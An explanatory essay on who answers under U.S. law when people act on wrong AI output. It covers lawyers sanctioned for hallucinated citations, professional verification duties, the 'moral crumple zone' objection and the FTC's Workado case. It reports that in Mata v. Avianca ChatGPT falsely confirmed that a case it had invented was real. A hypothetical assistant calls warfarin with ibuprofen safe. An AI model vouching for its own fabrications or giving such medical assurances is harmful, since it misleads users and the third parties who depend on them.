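# Who should answer when people rely on AI that is wrong: users or the companies that market it

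## How people come to rely on wrong AI output

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now answer legal, medical and everyday questions in fluent prose, and some of the answers are wrong. When someone acts on a wrong answer and harm follows, the usual explanations are that the person did not check it and that the company that sold the tool had described it as better than it was. Often both are true. Three bodies of United States law bear on who must answer for the harm, and they do not all place responsibility on the same party. They are licensed professionals' duties of competence, consumer-protection law on overstated claims, and product law on warnings and design.

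In a hypothetical case, a company advertises that its AI assistant answers legal and medical questions as accurately as an expert. A line of grey print below the text box says that AI can make mistakes. A lawyer who has missed a filing deadline asks the assistant for a precedent that would excuse the delay. The assistant invents one, with a case name, court and year, and the lawyer cites it in a brief. The judge rejects the brief, and the lawyer's client loses the claim. A local clinic uses the same assistant, with the same notice, to handle routine questions on its website. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, but the assistant replies without hedging that the combination is safe, and the patient ends up in hospital.

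Several parties could have prevented this. The developer, which trained the underlying language model, could have trained it to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. The marketer, which sells the product and describes its abilities whether or not it built the model, could have promised less or tested its claims first. The clinic, as a deployer (an organisation that offers an AI system to its own customers, staff or patients), could have routed drug questions to a nurse. The users could have checked the output. This would have taken the professional user, whose licence requires skill in judging the output, a few minutes with a case-law database, but the lay user, who has no such training, would first have had to suspect that the question was dangerous. The client, a third person whom the error could hurt, never saw the assistant and could at most have asked how the lawyer did the research.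 One company can have more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, both develops the models behind ChatGPT and markets ChatGPT.

Researchers call what the lawyer and the patient did overreliance. A more exact term is misplaced reliance, which means acting on wrong AI output when checking or declining it would have avoided the harm. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. People can distrust a tool and still use its answer because they are short of time. Ignoring good answers has drawbacks too, so simply getting people to use AI less may not be an improvement. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 reports from a public database of AI incidents. The number involving overreliance grew as AI use spread, and their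 share of all incidents did not fall over the decade. What enters such a database depends heavily on press attention, so the trend is a rough guide at best.

### Two errors

People can come to rely on wrong AI output through two different mistakes. They may overestimate how reliable the tool is in general, as when a patient thinks an assistant is almost always right because the advertisement said so. Or they may fail to check a particular output, as when a lawyer doesn't look up a case the tool cited. Either mistake can occur without the other. A lawyer who knows the tool's error rate and has read about invented citations can still file a brief late at night without checking the database. A nurse who thinks the tool is infallible may still look up every dose because the hospital requires it.

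A user who knows how often a tool is wrong still does not know which answers to check. If the tool is wrong once in twenty answers, the chance of at least one error in twenty answers is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the errors are independent). *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) draws a similar distinction for the models themselves. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and it discriminates if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that assigns 60 per cent confidence to every answer, and is right 60 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. People fall short on both counts. In the experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), users' confidence tracked the accuracy of the answers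 less well than the models' own confidence did. The parallel with users' errors is not exact, since a person may know which answer looks doubtful and still not check it.

The remedies researchers propose divide in much the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts them into those that push users to weigh the evidence and those that teach users how reliable the system is.

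A user's false belief about an AI tool and failure to check its output are connected, because what people believe about a tool's general reliability affects how often they think checking is worth the trouble. Someone who thinks the tool is wrong one time in a thousand has far less reason to spend ten minutes looking something up than someone who thinks it is wrong one time in twenty. A capability claim (a statement, name or image used in marketing to show buyers what an AI product can do or how accurate it is) can therefore be part of the reason a user didn't check. A marketer who replies that the user should have checked has to account for how its own claims made checking seem less necessary.

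### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Everyday talk of "trusting the AI" blurs the steps between reading an answer and acting on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates these steps in a review of research on people who use chatbots to get something done. Scepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking the response against a source other than the AI, so asking the same assistant whether a case it cited is real would not count. Reliance is letting the response affect the decision.

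On this account, readers may doubt a response because something in it looks wrong, such as an inconsistency or a clash with what they already know. They may also doubt it because they know that its kind of content is error-prone or high-stakes, as with citations, numbers and medical guidance, even if nothing in the response looks wrong. The invented case the lawyer relied on had a plausible name and court, so only knowledge about citations in general could have prompted doubt.

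People can easily take one of these steps without the others. The lawyer may have had doubts but filed without verifying anything. The patient might have ignored the assistant's advice because they disliked its tone, without ever finding the error. Verification may also fail. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test of language models on Thai court decisions, describes a woman who claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund after her sister's death. The court refused in 2014 because the section then in force did not name siblings among the heirs. A later amendment added them, and a model that read the amended text answered that the woman was entitled to the money. Anyone who checked that answer against today's statute book would find siblings listed in the section and think the answer was right.

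The distinction between scepticism, verification and reliance matters partly because different legal rules apply to each. A professional's duty of competence is largely a duty to verify, a disclaimer is meant to make users sceptical, and a claim for damages usually fails unless somebody relied on the output. The distinction also limits what the research can establish because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, nearly every study measures reliance and few measure scepticism or verification directly. If a general disclaimer (a standing notice that the AI may be wrong, which does not say where) leaves reliance unchanged, people may never have noticed it, may have noticed it but not checked the output, or may have checked and missed the error.

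Blanchard and colleagues also observe that the organisation posting the disclaimer often promotes the tool as reliable or already vetted, which invites users to treat the output as checked. They acknowledge that how strongly marketing has this effect is an empirical question.

### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model generates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns patterns from a large body of text, and the paper proves that this produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.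 Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests developers use to judge their models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises the score, as it does for a student in an exam. The model generates false statements by the same process as true ones, so they read just as fluently.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the effect of the scoring with two models' results on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly everything and was right on 24 per cent of the questions and wrong on 75. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52 per cent and was right on 22 per cent and wrong on 26. A marketer could advertise the older model as the more accurate of the two without stating a false number. But declining to answer can also withhold correct information. In a simulation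 by Yona and colleagues, a model with a typical ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones had to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25 per cent to 5. Yona and colleagues would prefer models to express doubt about particular answers, and they use the word "hallucination" only for errors made without suitable qualification.

Error rates have fallen a great deal. On real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing on, OpenAI found that 12.9 per cent of GPT-4o's factual claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5 per cent for the thinking version of GPT-5, released in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) documents the August update of that model, the larger version of which made roughly 60 per cent fewer factual errors than its predecessor on three sets of hard prompts, one of them medical, legal and financial. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records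 a further substantial drop a month later. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) runs a quiz that subtracts credit for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. In November 2025 the best models scored barely above zero, which means they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. On the firm's current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which omits questions that had become too easy, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 out of 100.

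Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent of those questions correctly but still gets about one in eight wrong, if the score is simply right answers minus wrong ones. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), four leading models read Indian outpatient prescriptions and invented between 2.3 and 3.7 details per run. Many of these were about the medicines, most often a drug's generic name, which the models had to infer because the prescription does not print it.

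Reliability also varies considerably between models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues ranked 33 models on questions of Thai law, using a bar-exam marking scheme. With a search tool, the best model scored 7.78 out of 10, and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) scored 6.39. Without the tool, only five of the open-weight models could recall any Thai law. Buyers can seldom tell from a product's name what kind of model it uses, so they depend largely on the marketer for that information.

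### The legal routes

American law offers several ways to hold someone responsible for the two accidents. They differ in who can use them, and some don't compensate the injured person.

Court sanctions and professional discipline apply to the licensed user. If a lawyer files invented authorities, a judge may fine the lawyer or order them to pay the opponent's costs, whether or not the opponent asks. Anyone may complain to a state bar or medical board, but only the licensing authority, or the court that supervises it, can suspend the professional or take away the licence. The client normally receives no compensation from either sanctions or discipline.

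Government agencies can take action against companies that market products deceptively. Under the Federal Trade Commission's test, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances (FTC, 2025). The agency can obtain an order to stop the practice, but companies generally face fines only for breaking such an order or a specific trade rule. To win money back for consumers after an administrative order, the agency must bring a further lawsuit and meet a harder standard of proof. Private litigants cannot enforce the FTC Act, according to the handbook chapter *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*, but state attorneys general have similar statutes, and many states let consumers sue under them.

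Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product sue the manufacturer or seller for damages, even without a contract between them. The defect may be a flawed design or a missing warning. It generally covers bodily injury and property damage but not financial loss alone, so it suits the patient far better than the lawyer's client. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

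Someone who suffers a loss by relying on a false statement can sue whoever made it for damages for misrepresentation, but must show that the reliance was justified. Fraud requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Negligent misrepresentation requires only that the speaker was careless about its truth, though courts limit who may sue for it.

Negligence, also a claim for damages, is the most general private claim and has four elements. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of reasonable care. The defendant must have breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person or, for a professional, a competent member of the profession would have done. The breach must have caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it and was a foreseeable kind of result. Finally, the claimant must have suffered actual harm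 of a kind the law compensates.

The patient's case against the clinic fits these elements fairly well. Most of the argument will likely be about whether a reasonable clinic would have let an assistant answer drug questions unsupervised. The clinic would reply that the patient could have called a pharmacist, but in most states that reduces the damages without barring the claim. The client suing the lawyer can easily show duty and breach, but causation is the obstacle. If no genuine precedent would have excused the late filing, the claim was lost before the lawyer opened the assistant, and the invented case caused no loss that a court can compensate. The client has an even weaker case against the marketer, because the client never dealt with the company and lost only money, and courts are reluctant to find a duty of care to strangers on those facts.

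## The professional's duty to check

The lawyer in the opening example has the clearest legal duty to catch the invented case. Each American state writes its own rules of conduct for lawyers, and nearly all follow the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) publishes. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which it defines as the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". Under Comment 8 to that rule, lawyers should also keep up with the benefits and risks of the technology relevant to their practice. A lawyer can therefore fall short of this standard either by not knowing that language models invent cases or by knowing it and filing the output without reading it.

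In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied the rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which Muchman (2024) praised as thoughtful guidance in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Under the opinion, lawyers need not become AI experts. They may learn what a tool can do or draw on someone else's expertise, according to *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a guide from Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task, but they must carefully review anything that goes to a court.

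The duty extends to other people's work. Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that its lawyers follow the rules, and the committee concluded that this requires managers to set a clear policy on AI. Rule 5.3 imposes a similar responsibility for the work of nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors.

Lawyers also owe duties to the court. Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or to leave one uncorrected. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a federal trial court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who believes an invented case is real may escape Rule 3.3, which covers only knowing violations, but still breaches Rule 11 if a reasonable inquiry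 would have exposed the invention. Rule 11 also binds people who represent themselves, to whom the professional rules do not apply.

A lawyer can use an AI tool to draft a filing but is still responsible for checking it. The certification concerns the signer's own inquiry, and the tool has no law licence and no duty to the court. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, placed the breach "at the point of signing and filing". On that view, it generally makes no difference whether a person or a program invented a cited case.

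### Discipline without a loss

Courts and licensing authorities can penalise a lawyer for unchecked citations even if they caused no loss. But a client who sues for malpractice (professional negligence) usually has to prove that the original claim would have succeeded if the lawyer had done the work properly (the "case within the case").

Clients often cannot prove that their lawyer's invented citations caused them a loss. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks these cases, told AFP that some lawyers who file invented citations still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). Others lose cases that no real authority would have saved. *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026) quotes earlier courts' observation that AI tools are more likely to invent an authority when few or no real ones support the point. If so, invented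 citations will tend to turn up in weak cases, where clients have the most trouble proving a loss.

A court's penalty can itself cause a loss. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon dispute between siblings over a family winery, the judge permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims because of the briefs filed on their behalf. Joanne Couvrette had sought $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. To recover that from her lawyers, she would have to prove that the claims were good and contend with the judge's finding that she shared responsibility. The defendants had presented unrebutted evidence that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself.

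### The court record since 2023

The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. Two lawyers relied on decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and got the reply that it was. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and ordered them to write to their client and to the six judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions.

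At that time a lawyer could plausibly claim to have been surprised. In June 2026, AFP quoted a judge who wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse". The judge fined the lawyer in that case $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course. Large firms have the problem too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street firm with more than 900 lawyers, apologized for a filing that contained hallucinations. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court publicly reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor, over fabricated quotations in a brief that he had drafted with AI and not verified. The court said it would ordinarily have gone further, but Renfer had already suffered professional consequences.

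*Couvrette* produced the largest money penalty among the American cases in Charlotin's database as of October 2026. Three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained eight fabricated quotations. When the defendants pointed this out, the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, filed amended briefs that dropped the fake authorities but kept the statements of law they had supported. The judge called this an attempted cover-up.

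The judge based the fine on a scale from a state appeals court. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (Lagesen, 2025), that court responded to a brief full of fabricated law by charging $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. On that scale Brigandi owed $15,500. The judge added $94,704.38 for the defendants' legal fees and assigned 85 per cent of it to Brigandi, bringing Brigandi's total to $95,998.72. Timothy Murphy, the Oregon lawyer whose participation the court required because Brigandi had no Oregon licence, owed the remaining $14,205.66. Murphy had not written or signed the briefs. The judge accepted that a lawyer in that position need not ordinarily verify the lead lawyer's citations, but held that Murphy had wrongly chosen to exercise no oversight. Brigandi has since denied ever using AI and, as of June 2026, had not paid the fine.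 The plaintiffs have appealed.

In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, decided *Whiting*, a case that arose from a dispute over a town fireworks show. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in the plaintiff's briefs and ordered the two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to explain how they had checked them and whether they had used AI. The lawyers replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. Judge Bush, writing for the court, fined them $15,000 each and made them jointly liable for the opponents' legal fees and double the court costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court made no finding that AI had produced the citations, since the lawyers never answered that question. They had breached their duty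 whether or not they had used AI.

Press accounts of the *Whiting* penalty are unreliable. Reddick (2026), in *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, reported a fine of $45,000 for each lawyer and a total of $116,315, but the court's order fined each lawyer $15,000 for all three appeals together. With the $26,315 in fees that Reddick reports, the total is about $56,315, excluding costs.

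Two weeks later the Third Circuit issued its first ruling on the subject. Daniel Pallen had represented a client against the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and argued that the agency had departed from its past practice. He relied mainly on summaries of eight earlier DEA rulings, which a non-lawyer had generated with AI. Seven summaries were badly wrong, and the eighth described a ruling that did not exist. The government's lawyers listed the errors in their response. Pallen, who still had not read the rulings, told the court that these were "minor discrepancies". He looked up the rulings only when the court demanded copies, more than seven months after the first brief.

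In *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*, all three judges agreed that Pallen had breached the duty of competence, but they split over candour. Chung (2026), writing for the majority, found no breach of Rule 3.3 because a lawyer who has not read a ruling may not know that a description of it is false. The majority imposed only a reprimand. Chung wrote that a fine would have been likely if the court had addressed AI before and had warned Pallen that Rule 1.1 was at issue.

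Judge Roth, dissenting in part, wanted a harsher sanction. Roth argued that a legal argument is the lawyer's own assertion, unlike the client's account of the facts. A comment to Rule 3.3 allows such an assertion only if the lawyer knows it is true or believes it after a "reasonably diligent inquiry", and Pallen had made no inquiry. Roth also saw no need for a first warning about AI, because lawyers have always had to check what they file. The majority replied that the comment concerns statements of fact. That may be the better reading of the text, but it oddly puts a lawyer who reads a case and misdescribes it in more danger under the candour rule than one who reads nothing. The lawyer who reads nothing still breaches the duty of competence, but only through carelessness.

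The majority and the dissent both held Pallen responsible, but they differed over which rules Pallen had broken and how severe the penalty should be. The opinions do not support the Philadelphia Inquirer, which presented the split as part of a debate over whether the lawyer or the technology is responsible for such errors.

The case that comes closest to the marketer's role is *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was appealing the length of his client's prison sentence. A staff member uploaded documents to CoCounsel, an AI product that Thomson Reuters sells through its legal database Westlaw, and Howe spent six hours building on the draft it produced. The judges became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". The authorities cited in the brief were all real, but it included three quotations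 that did not exist and said that one decision had reversed a longer sentence when the court had upheld it.

Howe, who had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, admitted the failure and cited unfamiliarity with the program. The court replied that lawyers must understand how a tool can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Lawyers therefore have little room to argue in their defence that a reputable company sold the product, even though some companies have advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations. The court also faulted Howe for leaving staff to supervise the AI's work. It removed Howe from the case, denied Howe any pay for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. The client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

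Courts agree on the duty to verify but differ on the penalty, as the law firm Kegler Brown notes in comparing *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week. The penalty seems to depend largely on what the lawyer does after someone notices the error. The Ninth Circuit suspended the lawyer in *Lnu* from practising before it for six months, and said the penalty was severe because the lawyer had repeatedly failed to be candid. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), in the Washington State Bar Association's NWSidebar, describes an Oregon firm that satisfied the court by promptly admitting to two AI-generated citations and correcting the problem.

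### Counting the cases and deterring them

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, is the usual measure of the problem. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on material an AI invented, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025. By 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). Somewhat more than half of the entries have involved people representing themselves, whom professional discipline does not cover, and lawyers account for most of the rest.

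The tenfold rise in the database's count over fifteen months doesn't prove that sanctions don't work, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in either period. Bush did draw that conclusion in *Whiting*, writing that the continuing stream of cases showed smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate". But if the number of filings prepared with AI grew twentyfold, the rate of detected errors fell by half while the count rose tenfold. Judges and opponents have also learned what to look for, which raises the count even if lawyers behave no worse.

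The count also leaves out errors that nobody caught. Charlotin told NPR that there were probably "many, many, many more". A made-up case is fairly easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing, but a false quotation from a real case, as in *Farris*, is found only if someone reads the decision. The database is good evidence that the problem is widespread and persistent, but it cannot show how often lawyers fail to check or whether they have started checking more.

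Individual cases give some reason to doubt that fines deter lawyers from citing cases they haven't checked. According to Law360's *Pa. Atty Sanctioned Over Bogus Citations*, Judge Kai Scott fined Raja Rajan $5,000 for citing made-up cases after an earlier $2,500 penalty for the same thing, and threatened to refer Rajan to the state disciplinary board if it happened again. Scott also ordered Rajan to take courses on AI and legal ethics. Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* describes such orders as a growing trend among federal judges. One repeat offender proves little about lawyers in general, because the lawyers whom the first fines scared into checking don't appear in the record.

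The size of the fines matters too. Suppose that checking a citation takes five minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, or $25, that one in twenty of the tool's citations is made up, and that courts catch half of those. With Oregon's fine of $500, the expected fine for leaving a citation unchecked is $12.50 (0.05 × 0.5 × $500), so a lawyer who cared only about money would not check. The *Couvrette* judge worried about this kind of calculation, wrote that "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", and added the opponents' fees for that reason. Together the fine and fees came to about $4,790 for each false citation or quotation, which raises the expected penalty to about $120 and makes checking clearly worthwhile.

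The calculation depends heavily on how often the lawyer thinks the tool invents citations. A lawyer who thinks it invents one in a thousand would put the expected penalty at about $2.40, even at the *Couvrette* price. Capability claims that inflate confidence in a tool therefore weaken the deterrent. Lawyers also worry about their reputations and licences, so these sums understate what they stand to lose, but inflated confidence makes those losses seem less likely too.

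UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions an amendment to one set of court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This adds little to what Rule 11 already requires of lawyers in federal court. Its practical use is to remind lawyers when they file, so that even one who trusts the tool has to consider whether anyone has checked the citations.

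### Checking the other side's citations

Opposing lawyers are often the first to find an invented case. They did so in *Mata* and *Couvrette*, the government's lawyers did so in *McCarthy*, and in *Whiting* a footnote in the city's brief prompted the court's inquiry. Courts have begun to expect opposing lawyers to catch fabrications. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of fabricated quotations but refused to award the other side its fees, because its lawyers had not alerted the court and seemed to have learned of the problem only from the court's order.

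No Model Rule expressly tells lawyers to verify an opponent's citations, but the expectation follows fairly naturally from the duty of competence, since it is hard to answer an argument without reading the cases behind it. *Noland* adds a financial reason to check. The respondents there missed the fake citations and received no fees, while the defendants in *Couvrette* and the city in *Whiting* flagged the fakes and obtained orders for their fees.

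Expecting opposing lawyers to catch fake citations is an appealing safeguard because they have the skill to check and good reason to look for errors. But their clients, who never chose to use the AI, pay for the hours spent searching for cases that don't exist, and recover the money only if the court awards fees and the other lawyer can pay them. An opponent without a lawyer may have neither the training nor the legal database subscription needed to check. The opponent's review therefore works best as a second check, and it would be unfair to excuse the lawyer who signed the filing because the opponent missed the error.

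### Doctors and AI advice

The same principle applies in medicine. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, recommended in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for care in which they use AI. It said they should be able to give a reason for following an AI recommendation and should record their reasons for departing from one. Each state board decides whether to adopt this guidance.

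In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen applied the ordinary malpractice standard, the care expected of a competent physician, to doctors who use AI advice. Suppose an AI system recommends several times the usual dose of a cancer drug. A doctor who follows the advice and harms the patient would probably be liable, because the dose departs from standard care. One who ignores it and gives the usual dose would probably not be liable, even if the higher dose would have saved the patient. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. Price, Gerke and Cohen expected this to change if following AI advice became part of standard care.

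Two experiments suggest that overriding an AI carries a legal risk of its own before a jury. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults versions of a case in which a patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended something unusual, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care. In a 2025 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues found that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. Participants in both experiments were responding to short written descriptions, not sitting on juries that had heard expert witnesses.

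The comparison with lawyers fails because lawyers can check AI output more easily than doctors can. A lawyer can look up a citation and learn for certain whether the case exists. A doctor who doubts an AI reading of a scan can look at the scan again or ask a colleague, but may still not know who is right, and trials show that experts often miss AI errors. "Verify the output" is therefore a much vaguer instruction for a doctor with a risk score than for a lawyer with a list of cases.

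### The last human in the chain

The most serious objection to relying on the professional's duty is that it punishes the last person in the chain while the company that sold the tool pays nothing. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies people's work with automated systems, calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, and so protect the system and its makers, despite having had little control over what went wrong. One example was Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation, with little practice at flying by hand because of automation.

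The sanctions cases fit part of this description. None of the court orders discussed here penalized a software company. In *Farris*, Howe lost the fee and the client, while the seller of CoCounsel was not a party. Sellers promote these tools largely as a way to save time, and a lawyer who checks every line loses some of that saving. If only users are penalized, the seller has less reason to make errors rarer or easier to spot.

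The cases fit Elish's account less well on control. The pilots of Flight 447 had a few minutes to understand what was happening, whereas Pallen had more than seven months and needed only to look up eight rulings. During that time the government pointed out the errors one by one. A lawyer decides whether to use the tool and whether to file the result, and can check every citation before filing.

The main reply to the objection is that the client and the court have no other protection. Neither can inspect the tool, and often neither knows that the lawyer used one. Rule 11 gives a judge power over the people who sign and file, not over a software company that has never appeared in the case. If lawyers could blame the AI, nobody before the court would be responsible for the brief's accuracy, and judges would have to verify every citation themselves. Bush described having to do this in *Whiting*.

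This is a convincing reason for lawyers to answer to the court, but it does not excuse the seller. Sanctioning Howe does not settle whether the product was accurately marketed or reasonably designed, and a regulator or an injured buyer could still raise those questions elsewhere. The reply also depends on checking being practical. It is strong for a lawyer who only needs to open a database, but much weaker for a doctor who must decide within minutes whether to override a system that is usually right.

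## When a claim about AI capability is deceptive

The sanctions on lawyers don't address how companies describe the AI tools they sell. In the United States, regulating those descriptions is mainly the job of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Act doesn't define deception. The test that the FTC and the courts have developed depends much less on what the user should have done than the professional rules do.

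### The deception test

In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC defined a representation or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect whether people buy the product or how they use it. A representation can be a number, a demonstration or just a name, as in the long dispute over Tesla's "Autopilot". If the seller addresses a particular group, such as patients or small law firms, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

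The advertisement in the opening example expressly claimed that the assistant answers legal and medical questions as accurately as an expert. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and a patient could reasonably believe this one. The grey line about mistakes would probably not protect the marketer. The FTC has long held that fine print does not cure a misleading headline, and this line doesn't contradict the headline, since experts make mistakes too.

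A seller who makes a factual claim about performance implies that it has good grounds for the claim. Under the FTC's substantiation rule, set out in a 1984 policy statement, the seller must have a reasonable basis for the claim before making it. If the advertisement mentions tests, the seller must have those tests. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would consider adequate. The FTC can therefore win without proving that the product fails, and a marketer who guesses an accuracy figure has broken the law even if the guess turns out to be right. This matters a good deal for AI products because the seller can usually test them far more easily than anyone else can.

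The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone, or that any buyer relied on the claim and was harmed as a result. A buyer's carelessness does not excuse the seller either. The word "reasonably" excludes far-fetched readings of an advertisement, but it does not require buyers to test what a seller tells them. The marketer in the opening example could not defend itself against the FTC by arguing that the lawyer should have looked up the case. Whether a private buyer suing for damages may rely on the same claim is a separate question.

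Users' ability to check an AI's output matters more if the FTC charges a company under Section 5 with unfairness rather than deception. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A seller facing that charge can argue that users could easily have caught the error, which is one reason deception is the more natural charge for an inflated accuracy figure.

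### Workado's 98 per cent

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector that was supposed to distinguish AI-written text from human writing. On its website, Workado claimed that the detector was 98.3 per cent accurate and that its training material included blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, issued in August 2025, both claims were about a model that Workado had neither built nor tested. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online under the name "RoBERTa-academic-detector". They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its accuracy figure from the students' tests on academic text and advertised it to customers who mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other plain prose.

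A detector of this kind learns whatever features separate the two sets of text in its training data. Features that identify a ChatGPT abstract may be missing from a blog post, or from the output of the other models Workado named in its advertisements, such as Claude and Bard. A company that cites a high score on abstracts as evidence of accuracy on marketing copy is making a new claim, which needs its own test. The students had run such a test on non-academic text and published the results. Their model's best overall accuracy was 74.5 per cent, and it recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written passages.

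Overall accuracy, 74.5 per cent, counts correct answers on human and AI-written text together, while the 53.2 per cent covers AI-written text alone. If both figures came from one test with equal amounts of each, the model must have classified about 96 per cent of the human text correctly (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8). It would have missed nearly half of the AI text but seldom flagged human text as AI-written. The complaint's comparison with a coin toss is therefore fair for detecting AI text but not for the model as a whole, because a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human text. The FTC confused the two figures in its press release, which gave 53 per cent as the detector's "accuracy rate" on general content. The case doesn't depend on this error, since 74.5 per cent is also far below 98.3.

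Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges. Under the final FTC order, it may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence each time it makes or repeats them, since a figure that was true of one model may be false of its replacement. Workado must also keep its test data, a record of how it prevented overlap between training and test material, and its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected use. This last requirement directly addresses the problem behind the charges. The order lasts for 20 years and requires no payment.

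Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The agency declined, replying that a company's evidence may include independent tests and that the order already gave enough protection. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order mentions such a provision in its definitions but does not contain one. Buyers therefore still have to trust that the evidence exists. Workado did have to email its subscribers about the settlement, but the prescribed email omits the test results and expresses hope that customers will keep using the tool to improve their writing.

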